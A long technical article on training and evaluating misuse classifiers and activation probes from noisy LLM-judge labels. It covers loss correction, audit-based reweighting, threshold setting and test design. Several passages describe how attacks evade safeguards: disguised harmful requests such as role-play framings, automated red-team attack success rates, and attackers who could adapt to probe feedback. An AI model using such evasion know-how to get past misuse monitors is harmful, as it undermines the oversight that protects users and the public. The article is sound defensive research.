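An audit-based soft label is the estimated probability that a request is harmful, given its topic and the judge's verdict. On sensitive topics, 7,200 of 34,200 flagged requests are harmful, so the training target is 0.21 for a flagged request and 0.005 for an unflagged one. For ordinary-looking requests, the targets are 0.23 and 0.002. With these targets, a classifier that detects only the topic predicts exactly the right share of harmful requests in each group, as it does with correction by group, and every target is between 0 and 1.

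Soft labels separate harmful from benign requests less strongly than correction by group does. A classifier trained on soft labels that recognises plain harm will score it only 0.20, against 0.07 for benign sensitive requests, because most plainly harmful examples carry the target 0.21. With correction by group, the scores would be 1 and 0. Soft labels are safer when the error rates are uncertain or the classifier can memorise its training examples, and correction by group is better when the audit is large and the classifier is small.

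### What happened when researchers tried them

The strongest results for loss correction come from experiments in which researchers injected the label errors themselves. Patrini and colleagues trained two text classifiers on IMDB film reviews after flipping 5% of the labels in one class and 40% in the other. The error rates of the judge in the worked example are lopsided in the same direction. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled reviews.

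| Training loss | Word-embedding model | Recurrent model |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no injected errors | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Cross-entropy | 58.1% | 71.4% |
| Soft bootstrapping (label refurbishment) | 57.8% | 69.0% |
| Unhinged loss | 72.9% | 59.4% |
| Backward correction, true rates | 82.1% | 83.6% |
| Forward correction, true rates | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Backward correction, estimated rates | 77.0% | 82.3% |
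| Forward correction, estimated rates | 73.0% | 84.2% |

Correcting with the true error rates recovers most of the lost accuracy. Part of the gain probably comes from the decision threshold. Flipping 40% of one class's labels lowers the scores of its reviews, many of which fall below 0.5, and a lower threshold might have recovered some of them without any correction. The flips were also random within each class, as the theory assumes.

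The gains were much smaller on Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing images whose labels contain real errors. An image classifier reached 68.9% accuracy with cross-entropy, 69.1% with backward correction and 69.8% with forward correction. A likely reason is that the real errors depended on the image as well as the class. Poor estimates of the error rates are unlikely to be the cause, because the researchers estimated the rates from images with checked labels.

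Errors from language models seem to be hard in the same way. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT classifiers on labels from five language models. One task, SemEval, was to name the relation between two things in a sentence. Llama-3-70B was right on 47.5% of the test items, and a classifier trained on its labels reached 51.6%. When the researchers instead flipped half of the correct labels at random, the classifier reached 65.1%. Although the share of wrong labels was about the same, the language model's mistakes did more damage, presumably because they followed patterns the classifier could learn.

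Ye and colleagues tested one method based on the same idea as loss correction. It estimates how true classes turn into observed labels and uses this to adjust a trained classifier's predictions. It beat plain training in only five of 15 combinations of task, language model and prompt. Their own method is closer to repairing labels than to changing the loss. It looks for likely true labels among similar texts and refines them with a generative model. This method improved accuracy by about 7% on average.

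*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) reports the most direct comparison of losses on language-model labels. The task was to find names in text, such as those of people, places or chemicals, and classify them by type. Two large open models labelled four datasets with various prompts, and the researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on those labels.

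They also tested masking, which removes a word from the loss when the classifier disagrees with the word's label and its confidence is below a cut-off. The cut-off adjusts during training and needs no correct labels. One version masks any such word, while others mask only those that the labelling model left unmarked or only those that it marked as names. The table gives average F1 scores on correctly labelled test data.

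| Training loss | BC5CDR | NoiseBench | OntoNotes | Wikigold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 69.6 | 73.7 | 58.7 | 62.2 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 69.3 | 73.3 | 58.7 | 62.5 |
| Bootstrapping | 69.4 | 73.7 | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| Corrected log-likelihood | 69.4 | 73.9 | 58.8 | 62.3 |
| Masking, all doubtful words | 64.4 | 73.6 | 56.9 | 62.4 |
| Masking, unmarked words only | 70.7 | 73.5 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
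| Masking, marked words only | 68.8 | 75.7 | 56.6 | 63.2 |

Generalized cross-entropy, bootstrapping and the corrected likelihood all stayed within half a point of plain cross-entropy. Masking every doubtful word often did harm because it also removed many correct labels. Masking only one kind of error helped more, and in 9 of the 12 sets of labels the best loss targeted the most common kind of error. But the best loss gained only 0.8 to 2.0 points over cross-entropy on each dataset. In a separate comparison, training on correct labels instead of a language model's labels raised F1 by 9 to 17 points.

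For a misuse classifier, the obvious counterpart is to mask doubtful flags and leave the benign labels alone, since wrong flags make up 94% of the judge's errors in the worked example. The audit would show which kind of error dominates, which a developer can't know without some correct labels, according to Merdjanovska and colleagues. But masking doubtful flags would also remove correct flags on disguised requests. The developer could limit the masking to sensitive topics and have people review the 3,500 flags on ordinary-looking requests.

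None of these experiments tests a misuse probe, and published comparisons of these losses on misuse probes are hard to find. Finding names and classifying reviews are different from detecting rare harm that users try to hide, and accuracy and F1 are poor measures of performance when 99% of traffic is benign. Alfano and colleagues trained the Iris probe with a form of cross-entropy that treats every judge label as correct once the doubtful chunks are removed.

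Developers of misuse probes have adapted the loss mainly to account for where harm appears in a text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had one label for each exchange, so the harmless words at the start of a harmful exchange were labelled harmful. Their loss gives more weight to the tokens with the highest scores, which lets the probe score the opening as harmless. They found that this weighting, together with averaging scores over neighbouring tokens, greatly improved the probe. The weighting doesn't help when the label for the whole exchange is wrong, and it may worsen the effect of the error. When the judge flags a harmless exchange, the highest-scoring tokens are likely to be the alarming words, and the loss raises their scores the most.

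A developer can run the missing comparison of losses with little compute, because a probe has few parameters and every loss can use the same stored activations and judge labels. Plain cross-entropy is the baseline, and correction by group is the most promising alternative where the audit has good estimates. The comparison needs reference labels and a separate result for disguised requests, because a loss can improve the overall score without improving performance on those requests.

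## Training on human and judge labels together

A developer who has paid for human reference labels can train on them as well as use them to estimate error rates. These labels contain information that the judge's labels don't, such as which harmless requests the judge always flags. But the audit in the worked example produced only 3,000 of them, compared with a million judge labels, and the developer has to keep some for testing.

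### Human labels alone

The simplest approach is to discard the judge labels and train on the human labels alone, so a method that uses both should do better than that. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) found that many published methods for noisy labels don't. It tested them on eight English-language datasets, for tasks such as sorting news by topic and finding names, where the training labels came from noisy automatic sources. The methods trained on those labels but also used correct labels, often thousands, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Fine-tuning the same language model directly on the correct labels gave better results in almost every case.

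The researchers then reduced the number of correct labels. With fewer than five per class, COSINE, one of the best noisy-label methods, beat training on the correct labels. On most classification tasks, training on the correct labels matched COSINE with 10 to 20 per class. One name-finding task took 400 correctly labeled sentences, only 0.3% of the number COSINE trained on. When the researchers used noisy labels instead of correct ones to choose the methods' settings, the methods barely improved on the noisy labels.

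Ten examples per class are harder to get when one class is rare. In the worked example, finding ten harmful requests takes about 1,000 reviews of random requests or 47 of flagged ones. But the ten found among flagged requests would have little variety, because nine would be plain harm and only one disguised.

The noisy labels in these datasets often came from simple rules, such as keyword patterns. A capable judge's labels are probably more useful, so the result is a reason to run the human-only baseline but not to expect it to perform best.

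### A few harmful examples and many harmless ones

Training on human labels alone doesn't require equal numbers of harmful and benign examples. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (FAR AI, 2025), Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty. With between one and ten positive examples, adding many negative ones worked better on average than using a balanced set.

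They also had a language model write additional positive examples. This helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse. The plan to rewrite each confirmed harmful request ten times could therefore make the classifier worse, so a developer should test smaller numbers first. Probes on larger models needed fewer positive examples.

The judge's labels can supply the negatives, because nearly all the requests it labels benign are benign. In the worked example, a developer could train on the 287 harmful requests that people confirmed, the 788 flagged requests that people judged benign, and a large number of unflagged requests. Nobody seems to have tested this mixture on misuse, and some of its supposed negatives would be harmful. People confirmed 81 disguised requests in the audit, but about 1,640 others remain among the unflagged requests. If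 the developer used all the unflagged requests and weighted every example equally, a classifier that recognised disguised requests would score them only 0.05.

### Judge labels first, human labels after

In staged training, the classifier learns first from the judge labels and then from the human ones. When Zhu, Shen and colleagues tried this with their noisy labels, plain training on those labels followed by 6,000 steps on correct ones did at least as well as the elaborate methods followed by the same second stage. With 50 correct labels per class, however, staged training beat training on the correct labels alone by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

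The second stage works best when many of its labels differ from those in the first stage. Performance was highest when about 50% of the correct labels matched the noisy ones, and it dropped substantially when more than 70% did. In the worked example, a random sample would match the judge's labels 97% of the time, so training on it would improve the classifier little. The three-stratum audit matches them 71% of the time.

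Zhu, Shen and colleagues also found that early in training, a model with more pre-training fits the correct labels better than the noisy ones, even when it trains only on noisy labels. Stopping training then gives a better starting model. This may help less with judge labels, because the judge is also a pre-trained language model and its mistakes may be easy for another one to fit.

A linear probe needs extra care. With the usual penalty on large weights, its training objective has a single minimum, so a second stage that runs to completion ends in the same place wherever it started. The first stage would then have no effect. The developer can stop the second stage early, or replace the usual penalty with one on the distance from the first-stage weights θ₀:

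loss on human labels + (μ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

A large μ keeps the probe close to what it learned from the judge, and a small one lets the human labels dominate.

### Giving human labels more weight

A developer can also put all the labels into one training set and count each human label *k* times. With *k* = 1, the human labels hardly matter. Suppose again that all 27,000 wrong flags on sensitive topics fall on one recognisable kind of harmless request. Reviewers corrected 716 of them, so a classifier would score these requests

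26,284 / (26,284 + 716*k*)

That is 0.97 with equal weights, 0.50 with *k* = 37 and 0.04 with *k* = 1,000. At *k* = 1,000, the human labels have three times the total weight of the judge labels, and the method is close to human-only training. No finite weight removes the error completely, because the other 26,284 wrong flags remain in the loss.

Weighting is stable and easy to implement, but the evidence for it is not encouraging. Zhu, Shen and colleagues found that some other ways of combining correct and noisy labels did considerably worse than staged training.

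### The residual correction

The residual correction uses the reviewed requests to estimate how much the judge's errors distort the loss, and subtracts that amount. Write *N* for the number of requests, *s*ᵢ for the classifier's score on request *i*, ỹᵢ for the judge label, *y*ᵢ for the reference label and *c*ᵢ for the chance that the audit selects the request. The loss is

*L* = (1/*N*) { Σ ℓ(*s*ᵢ, ỹᵢ) over all requests + Σ [ℓ(*s*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − ℓ(*s*ᵢ, ỹᵢ)] / *c*ᵢ over audited requests }

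To prove that it is unbiased, let *R*ᵢ be 1 if the audit selects request *i* and 0 otherwise. The request then contributes

ℓ(*s*ᵢ, ỹᵢ) + (*R*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ) [ℓ(*s*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − ℓ(*s*ᵢ, ỹᵢ)]

Since *R*ᵢ is 1 with probability *c*ᵢ, the average of *R*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ is 1. The expected contribution is therefore

ℓ(*s*ᵢ, ỹᵢ) + ℓ(*s*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − ℓ(*s*ᵢ, ỹᵢ) = ℓ(*s*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

For any fixed classifier, the expected value of *L* is thus the loss the developer would get if people had labelled every request. The judge label cancels, so its errors can depend on topic, disguise or anything else, and the developer doesn't need α and β, which loss correction requires.

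The proof requires correct reference labels and a known, nonzero chance that each request is selected for reference labeling. That chance can depend on the request and the judge's verdict, but not on the reference label. Auditing only flagged requests gives unflagged requests no chance of selection, so the judge's misses would stay in the loss uncorrected.

In the example of the 27,000 wrong flags, each of the 716 corrections has a weight of 37.7. Together they cancel all but 7 of the flags, so the classifier scores these requests close to 0.

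### Convexity and regularisation

With logistic loss, the correction takes a simple form. Let *z* be the raw score, before the probe squashes it to between 0 and 1. The cross-entropy loss is then

ℓ = ln(1 + e^*z*) − *yz*

and the difference between the human-label loss and the judge-label loss is (ỹ − *y*)*z*. This is zero wherever the reviewer and the judge agree, so only the 863 errors that the audit found contribute.

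For a linear probe, *z* = θ · *h*, where *h* is the vector of activations. (A constant entry in *h* covers any intercept.) The whole correction becomes *v* · θ, with

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ (ỹᵢ − *y*ᵢ) *h*ᵢ / *c*ᵢ over audited requests

The developer can compute this vector once, before training. It adds only a linear function to the probe's objective, so the objective stays convex, as it does with backward correction. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive the same vector for logistic regression and note that it doesn't depend on the parameters.

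A convex loss can still decrease without bound. The ordinary loss rises at most in proportion to *z*, so a steep enough linear term outweighs it. If a reviewed request counts as 942 missed ones and has a feature that no other request shares, it contributes ln(1 + e^*z*) − 942*z* to the loss, and this contribution keeps falling as the weight on that feature grows. A penalty such as (λ/2)‖θ‖² prevents this, because a squared term eventually outgrows any linear one. With a nonlinear probe, the loss is no longer guaranteed to be convex, and the probe can more easily single out individual requests.

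Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, used the correction to train image classifiers and found that minimising the corrected loss directly on small batches could make training unstable. They solved this by multiplying the correction by a factor that rises from near 0 to 1 during training. The classifier thus starts with the machine-written labels and gradually takes account of the correct ones, much as in staged training.

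### What one rarely sampled request can do

The audit's last stratum contains 500 disguised harmful requests that the judge missed, and the 1,000 reviews there will probably find none of them. In that case, all 500 count as benign in the loss. If reviewers do find one, it counts as 942 harmful requests, or 9% of the harmful requests in the corrected training data.

Suppose the one they find is a request for a toxin recipe presented as a scene from a hospital drama. The classifier would in effect train on 942 harmful hospital dramas, and might start to flag medical fiction.

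The correction is right on average but varies widely. Each missed request contributes 942 with probability 1/942 and 0 otherwise, which gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 31. Across all 500 missed requests, the correction adds 500 harmful requests on average, with a standard deviation of about 690. Gao and colleagues point out the same weakness in using such weights to estimate an average.

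The developer can review more requests in that stratum or cap the weights. A cap of 100, for example, would limit the damage from a single request but correct for only about a tenth of the stratum's misses on average.

### The statistical methods behind the correction

Angelopoulos and colleagues developed prediction-powered inference to estimate quantities such as averages from many machine predictions and a few correct labels. The estimate is the average prediction minus the average error on the labelled items. In one test, they needed 189 human labels to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms when they also used an image classifier's predictions, and 449 when they used human labels alone.

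Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proposed for social science, adds the selection probabilities. It replaces each label with

target = *g* + (*R*/*c*)(*y* − *g*)

where *g* is a prediction of the human label. Since cross-entropy is linear in the label, training on these targets with the judge label as *g* is exactly the residual correction.

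Egami and colleagues use a better *g*. They train a model on the human-labelled items to predict the human label from the machine's label and other features, and apply it only to items it wasn't trained on. The audit-based soft labels also improve *g*. For flagged requests on sensitive topics, replacing the judge's 1 with 0.21 reduces the average squared difference from the reference label from 0.79 to 0.17, so the correction has much less error to remove. The correction remains unbiased even if 0.21 is wrong. The soft labels can't help with the 942-fold weights, since *g* is close to 0 for nearly every request in the last stratum.

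Machine labels help more when they are more accurate. Egami and colleagues used 100 human labels to estimate the share of texts containing misinformation. The typical error was 5.0 percentage points with human labels alone and 4.3 when they added labels from a language model that was right 78% of the time. For toxicity, where the model was right only 57% of the time, the error fell from 5.0 to 4.9. Their method is for estimating such shares and regression results, and they say that classifying individual documents is outside its scope. The proof of unbiasedness also holds for training a classifier, but the measured reductions in error apply only to estimation.

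### How much correction to apply

The developer can adjust how much the judge labels count without introducing bias:

loss = human-label loss on audited requests + λ (judge-label loss on all requests − judge-label loss on audited requests)

The losses on audited requests are weighted by 1/*c*ᵢ. Setting λ = 0 gives human-only training, and λ = 1 gives the residual correction. The bracketed term averages zero, so λ changes only the variance. For estimating an average, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that a suitable λ guarantees a variance no higher than with human labels alone.

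Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, adjust λ during training. They focused on data with a subgroup on which the labelling model does badly, and a judge that over-flags sensitive topics creates the same problem. In their experiments with such subgroups, the method beat both ordinary pooling and versions with a fixed λ.

Unbiased methods have a limit, however. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that except in special cases, their variance can't fall below a floor proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of human labels. More judge labels don't lower it. They therefore accept some bias, which in its simplest form means multiplying the residual correction by a factor *a* between 0 and 1. If *B* is the size of the judge's bias and *V*/*n* the variance of the full correction, the part of the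 squared error that depends on *a* is

(1 − *a*)²*B*² + *a*²*V*/*n*

and the best factor is

*a* = *B*² / (*B*² + *V*/*n*)

The best *a* increases with the judge's bias and with the number of human labels in the audit. If it were 0.5 with 200 labels, it would be 0.91 with 2,000 and 0.99 with 20,000.

Frankel and colleagues estimate the balance during training. They tested their method on models that choose the better of two answers. They trained only the layer that turns a frozen language model's activations into a score, so the setup resembles training a probe. Humans labelled about 4,000 comparisons, 5% of the data, and another model (the teacher) labelled the rest. The table gives the accuracy on held-out comparisons.

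| Teacher's agreement with people | Human labels only | Pooled, equal weights | Unbiased, tuned λ | Adaptive bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling helped with the two better teachers and hurt with the other two, while the unbiased method never did worse than human-only training. The teacher in the last column agrees with people half the time, which is no better than chance. The adaptive method still gained five points with that teacher's labels, so part of the method's advantage must come from something other than accurate labels. The ranking of the methods is more believable than the size of the gaps, because the adaptive method scored 77% in a test with 1% human labels and a fifth of the teacher's labels flipped, but only about 68% in a separate comparison with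 more human labels and fewer flips.

Zhu, Ding and colleagues had mixed results with the residual correction. On a set of images in 100 classes, with correct labels for 20% of them, it beat pooling by 5.5 percentage points. On a version with a twelfth as many images, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other. For detecting objects around a self-driving car, the correction did better than pooling when a sixteenth of the labels were available, but worse when a quarter were.

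### Choosing a method for 200, 2,000 or 20,000 labels

The table shows what each budget would typically yield in the worked example if half the reviews go to the last stratum and a quarter to each of the others. The last column is the standard deviation of the estimated number of misses in the last stratum, where the true number is 500.

| Human labels | Harmful requests found | Disguised ones among them | Weight of a review in the last stratum | Standard deviation |
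|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 | 4 | 9,423 | 2,170 |
| 2,000 | 144 | 41 | 942 | 690 |
| 20,000 | 1,441 | 411 | 94 | 220 |

With 200 labels, the full residual correction is too noisy to use. Staged training with a short second stage is better, and the developer should compare it with a probe trained on the 14 confirmed harmful requests and many unflagged ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim measured the benefit of many negatives at about this scale, though not for misuse. In a simulation by Frankel and colleagues with 50 human labels and 5,000 machine labels, relying mostly on the machine labels worked best when they were accurate. The judge's flags in the worked example are inaccurate, so the preference for staged training is a judgement based on reasoning rather than on that simulation.

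With 2,000 labels, it makes sense to apply the correction only where the weights are moderate. The weights are 75 for flagged requests and 40 for suspicious unflagged ones, and these two strata contain 98% of the judge's errors. Leaving the last stratum uncorrected introduces a small, deliberate bias, because about 500 disguised requests keep their benign labels. This split also rests on reasoning, and no published experiment tests it. In the closest experiments, Frankel and colleagues used about 4,000 human labels, and both the unbiased and the adaptive method did at least as well as human labels alone.

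With 20,000 labels, the full correction becomes practical, since no request counts more than 94 times and the formula for *a* gives nearly the full correction. Training on human labels alone is also a strong alternative at this size. In the experiments of Zhu, Shen and colleagues, noisy labels had lost most of their value by 50 correct labels per class, and here there would be 1,441 harmful examples. But only 411 of those are disguised, spread over many kinds of disguise, so the judge labels may still add useful variety, though this is a guess. The developer can check by training both versions and comparing them on disguised requests.

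## Setting the threshold and testing the classifier

A developer who wants to compare versions of a classifier needs a test set. The easiest one to get is judge-labelled data held out from training, but testing on it only measures agreement with the judge. A classifier's score falls each time it correctly classifies an example that the judge mislabelled.

In the worked example, a perfect classifier flags the 10,000 harmful requests and nothing else. The judge flagged 8,000 of those and 37,700 requests in all, so when tested on the judge's labels, the perfect classifier appears to catch only 21% of harmful requests, and its other 2,000 flags count as false alarms. A classifier that copies the judge exactly, including its errors, scores 100%. A developer who used this test to compare training losses would probably reject the losses that successfully corrected for the judge's errors.

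### Rankings and thresholds when errors are random

If the judge's errors were random within each class, judge labels could still show which of two classifiers is better. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) shows this for the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random benign one.

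To see why, take a random request that the judge flagged and a random one that it didn't. If both labels are right, the classifier orders the pair correctly with probability AUC. If both are wrong, that probability is 1 − AUC. If only one is wrong, the two requests belong to the same true class, and the chance is one half. Together these cases give

AUC on judge labels = ½ + (*v* − *u*)(AUC − ½)

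where *v* is the judge's precision (0.212) and *u* is the share of unflagged requests that are harmful (0.002). A higher true AUC therefore always means a higher AUC on judge labels. But a perfect classifier gets only 0.61, and one with a true AUC of 0.90 gets 0.58. The gap between them has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.02, so the developer needs a much larger test set to detect it.

Thresholds and probabilities don't survive random errors. With plain cross-entropy, scores match the judge's flag rate, so a request with a true probability of harm of 0.5 scores

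0.03 + 0.77 × 0.5 = 0.415

A developer who keeps the usual score cut-off of 0.5 requires a 61% probability of harm. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the cut-off should be a true probability of 10/11, or 0.91, which corresponds to a score of 0.73. Loss correction with the right error rates puts the scores back on the true probability scale, so they need no conversion.

Developers often set the threshold by limiting false alarms instead, and judge labels distort this too. Suppose the classifier may flag at most 0.1% of the requests that the judge labels benign. About 0.2% of those requests are actually harmful, so a classifier that ranked requests perfectly would reach the limit by flagging only harmful ones. It would have to let through more than half of all harmful requests, despite raising no real false alarms. If the limit were 5%, the judge's misses would use up only about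 a twenty-fifth of it.

The developer can also limit the share of unlabelled traffic that the classifier flags, which doesn't require the judge. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set several of their thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. This works if harm is much rarer than the limit. In the worked example, 1% of requests are harmful, so a perfect classifier limited to flagging 0.1% of requests would catch only one in ten of the harmful ones.

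### When the errors follow the topic

Because the judge's real errors depend on the topic, even the ranking fails. The table compares AUCs in the worked example measured against the reference labels, hypothetical judge labels with random errors, and the actual judge labels.

| Classifier | Reference labels | Judge labels, random errors | Actual judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
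| Detects only whether the topic is sensitive | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Copy of the judge | 0.89 | n/a | 1.00 |

The topic detector appears far better than the perfect classifier when both are scored on the actual judge labels. The copy has no entry for random errors because no classifier can predict them on new requests. A classifier can, however, learn a bias against exploit code and repeat it on the test data.

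The correct threshold now also depends on the topic. With the error rates for each topic, a true probability of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.63 for sensitive requests and 0.16 for ordinary-looking ones. A developer who used 0.415 for both would flag too many sensitive requests and too few ordinary-looking ones.

### The Iris probe's results

The Iris probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks when tested against labels from its own judge. Alfano and colleagues estimated a standard error of 0.5 percentage points by resampling conversations while keeping their labels fixed, so this estimate doesn't account for mistakes in the labels. Detection also depended heavily on the threshold, falling to 65.0% when they allowed false alarms on 1% of benign validation conversations instead of 5%.

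The apparent false alarms are concentrated in conversations that also contain harm. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 21.0% of the benign-labelled chunks in those conversations, compared with 0.80% in wholly benign ones. The judge may have missed some of the harm. But the probe keeps a running summary of the conversation, so a harmful request may also raise its scores for the harmless text that follows. Harmless parts of an attack also tend to share its subject and vocabulary.

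Manual inspection supports the first explanation for at least some chunks, since many of the flagged, benign-labelled chunks in harmful conversations appeared to be harmful. The published rates imply about 9,500 such chunks. If half of them were harmful, the judge would have missed at least 16% of all harmful chunks, and the probe's real false positive rate in those conversations would be about 12% instead of 21%. But Alfano and colleagues don't report how many were harmful, and they describe inspecting only chunks the probe had flagged, so their inspection wouldn't reveal harm that both the judge and the probe missed.

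They left the labels and reported results unchanged, which was the right choice. Correcting only the labels that the probe contradicts would improve the probe's score without fixing the mistakes it shares with the judge.

The probe's first alert came before the first chunk labelled harmful in 279 of 2,828 harmful conversations, within that chunk in 1,586 and later in 795. The probe raised no alert in the other 168. A reviewer could also check the 279 early alerts to determine whether each was a false alarm or a sign of harm that the judge labelled late.

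Tests with labels from other sources are better evidence, and in those tests the probe's lead over general-purpose language models mostly disappears. CyberSecEval, a public benchmark from Meta, supplied 1,000 harmful requests about known attack techniques and 750 benign security requests. The scores below use the same scale as the comparison of chunk and conversation labels, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

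| Monitor | Requests labelled by the judge | CyberSecEval requests |
|---|---|---|
| Iris probe | 0.909 | 0.867 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.849 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.836 | 0.893 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.833 | 0.889 |

One would expect this if part of the probe's lead came from learning the judge's habits. But the probe may also just be weaker on unfamiliar material, since it learned from long conversations in which an AI agent uses tools, while CyberSecEval consists of isolated requests. To separate the two explanations, people would have to label a sample of the original test conversations.

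The probe did well in a test against recorded attacks. Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, had broken through Beam's own safeguards in 8.27% of its attempts. When Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks, the ones the probe missed made up only 0.56% of all attempts. The test relied on Gray Swan's judge, rather than the Iris judge, to decide which attacks had worked. Without the probe, at least one attack succeeded for 77 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested. With the probe, 16 behaviours still had at least one successful attack that went unflagged. Shade got no feedback from the probe, so an attacker who could see which attempts triggered it would probably do better.

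### Showing that a classifier has passed its judge

A classifier can outperform its judge by having better information, as well as by averaging out random errors. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports that a small classifier using a Llama model's activations detected malicious prompts better, in every category, than the same model did when prompted as a judge. The paper suggests that the activations contain information about malicious content that the model's answers don't reliably convey. The classifier still had a high false positive rate on benign prompts, so it is meant to be part of a larger system.

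Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found a related sign of independence between a probe and fine-tuned language models. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a language model's scores than two language models' scores did with each other, although all of them had learned from similar data. Averaging the probe's scores with those of one of the language models worked better than using either alone. However, a classifier that makes different errors doesn't necessarily make fewer, and the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the language models did.

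People can directly test whether the classifier is better than the judge by labeling the cases where the two disagree. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so only the disagreements can show which is better. Suppose a trained classifier in the worked example clears 28,025 of the judge's flags and adds 1,500 of its own. Reviewers who see neither verdict label 200 requests from each set. They find 6 harmful requests in the sample of cleared flags and 110 in the sample of new ones.

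These reviews show that the classifier avoids about 27,200 of the judge's wrong flags and adds about 675 new ones. They don't show that it catches more harm, because it catches about 825 harmful requests that the judge missed and misses about 840 that the judge caught, with a margin of error of roughly 670 on the difference. Reviewing 2,000 of the cleared flags instead of 200 would cut that margin to about 230.

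A developer should report false alarms and missed harm separately, because a classifier could be more accurate than the judge only by raising fewer false alarms. Comparing the classifier with the judge also leaves out the harm that both miss, so it can't replace a reference-labelled test set.

### Building the test set

Kramár and colleagues set a good example by reporting nine error rates instead of one. They measure false alarms on everyday requests, short and multi-turn requests that closely resemble attacks, and long texts from random traffic. They measure misses on short, multi-turn and long attacks, known jailbreaks, and attacks from automated red-teaming (searching for ways past the safeguards). The long texts, jailbreaks and red-teaming attacks appear only in the test data, so the results show how the probe handles kinds of input it never trained on.

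A reasonable test set for the worked example has the four groups in the table below. The classifier is the same one that disagreed with the judge above, and the last two columns apply the share it flagged in each group to the full million requests.

| Group | Test requests | Flagged in the test | Requests in the traffic | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, ordinary | 10,000 | 5 (0.05%) | 900,000 | 450 |
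| Benign, sensitive topic | 2,000 | 60 (3%) | 90,000 | 2,700 |
| Harmful, plain | 500 | 460 (92%) | 7,500 | 6,900 |
| Harmful, disguised | 1,000 | 450 (45%) | 2,500 | 1,125 |

The classifier catches 80% of harmful requests in the traffic, the same share as the judge, but its precision is 72%, compared with 21% for the judge. Measured against the judge's labels, it would appear to catch only 26%. The raw test totals overstate precision at 93%, because a far larger share of requests is harmful in the test set than in the traffic, and understate the detection rate at 61%, because disguised requests are over-represented. Both figures have to be recalculated for the traffic from the results for each group.

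The overall 80% also hides the classifier's main weakness, missing more than half of the disguised requests. A thousand disguised requests are enough to test ten kinds of disguise with 100 examples each, which gives the detection rate for each kind to within about ten percentage points. The test should include benign requests with the same disguises, because otherwise a classifier that flags all role play would score very well.

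False alarms on ordinary requests need a different approach because they are so rare. Five flags in 10,000 requests are compatible with a true rate from 0.02% to 0.12%, or about 150 to 1,050 wrong flags in the traffic. As with the judge's α, it takes less human review to run the classifier on a much larger set of unlabelled requests and have people check only the flags.

Several precautions keep the test honest:

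- Related items stay together. If the training data contains a harmful request, none of its rewrites should be in the test set. Alfano and colleagues kept related conversations in the same split, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested their probe only on attacks by people whose work had never entered the training data.
- At least one kind of disguise appears only in the test. Otherwise, the results show how well the classifier recognises disguises it has already seen.
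- The reference labels used for loss correction or training stay out of the test, including those used to choose between methods.
- Real and generated requests have separate results, since a language model's disguises may be easier to recognise than an attacker's.

Setting the threshold requires separate reference-labelled data. Kramár and colleagues drew their validation and test data from different distributions so that the threshold couldn't be fitted to the kind of data in the test. The same threshold often gives different results on new data. With the Iris threshold fixed at the 5% setting, the classifier flagged 2.5% of benign conversations in the synthetic campaign, 6.9% in deployment data and about 19% in the small set from Gray Swan. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 benign sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding work. A developer who moves a classifier to a new product should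 expect to set the threshold again.

### Shadow deployment, red-teaming and appeals

In a shadow deployment, the classifier scores live traffic but the system doesn't act on the scores, so the developer can see how often it would intervene before any user is affected. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their production system this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the two together would have refused 0.05%. Their earlier systems, calibrated to flag 0.1% of WildChat, flagged between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic, so calibrating on this public dataset gave the right order of magnitude but not the exact rate.

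Some flags are correct, so the flag rate doesn't measure the classifier's error rate. The developer still has to audit both flagged and unflagged requests, as with the judge's labels. Shadow traffic is ideal for this because users haven't yet changed their behaviour in response to blocks.

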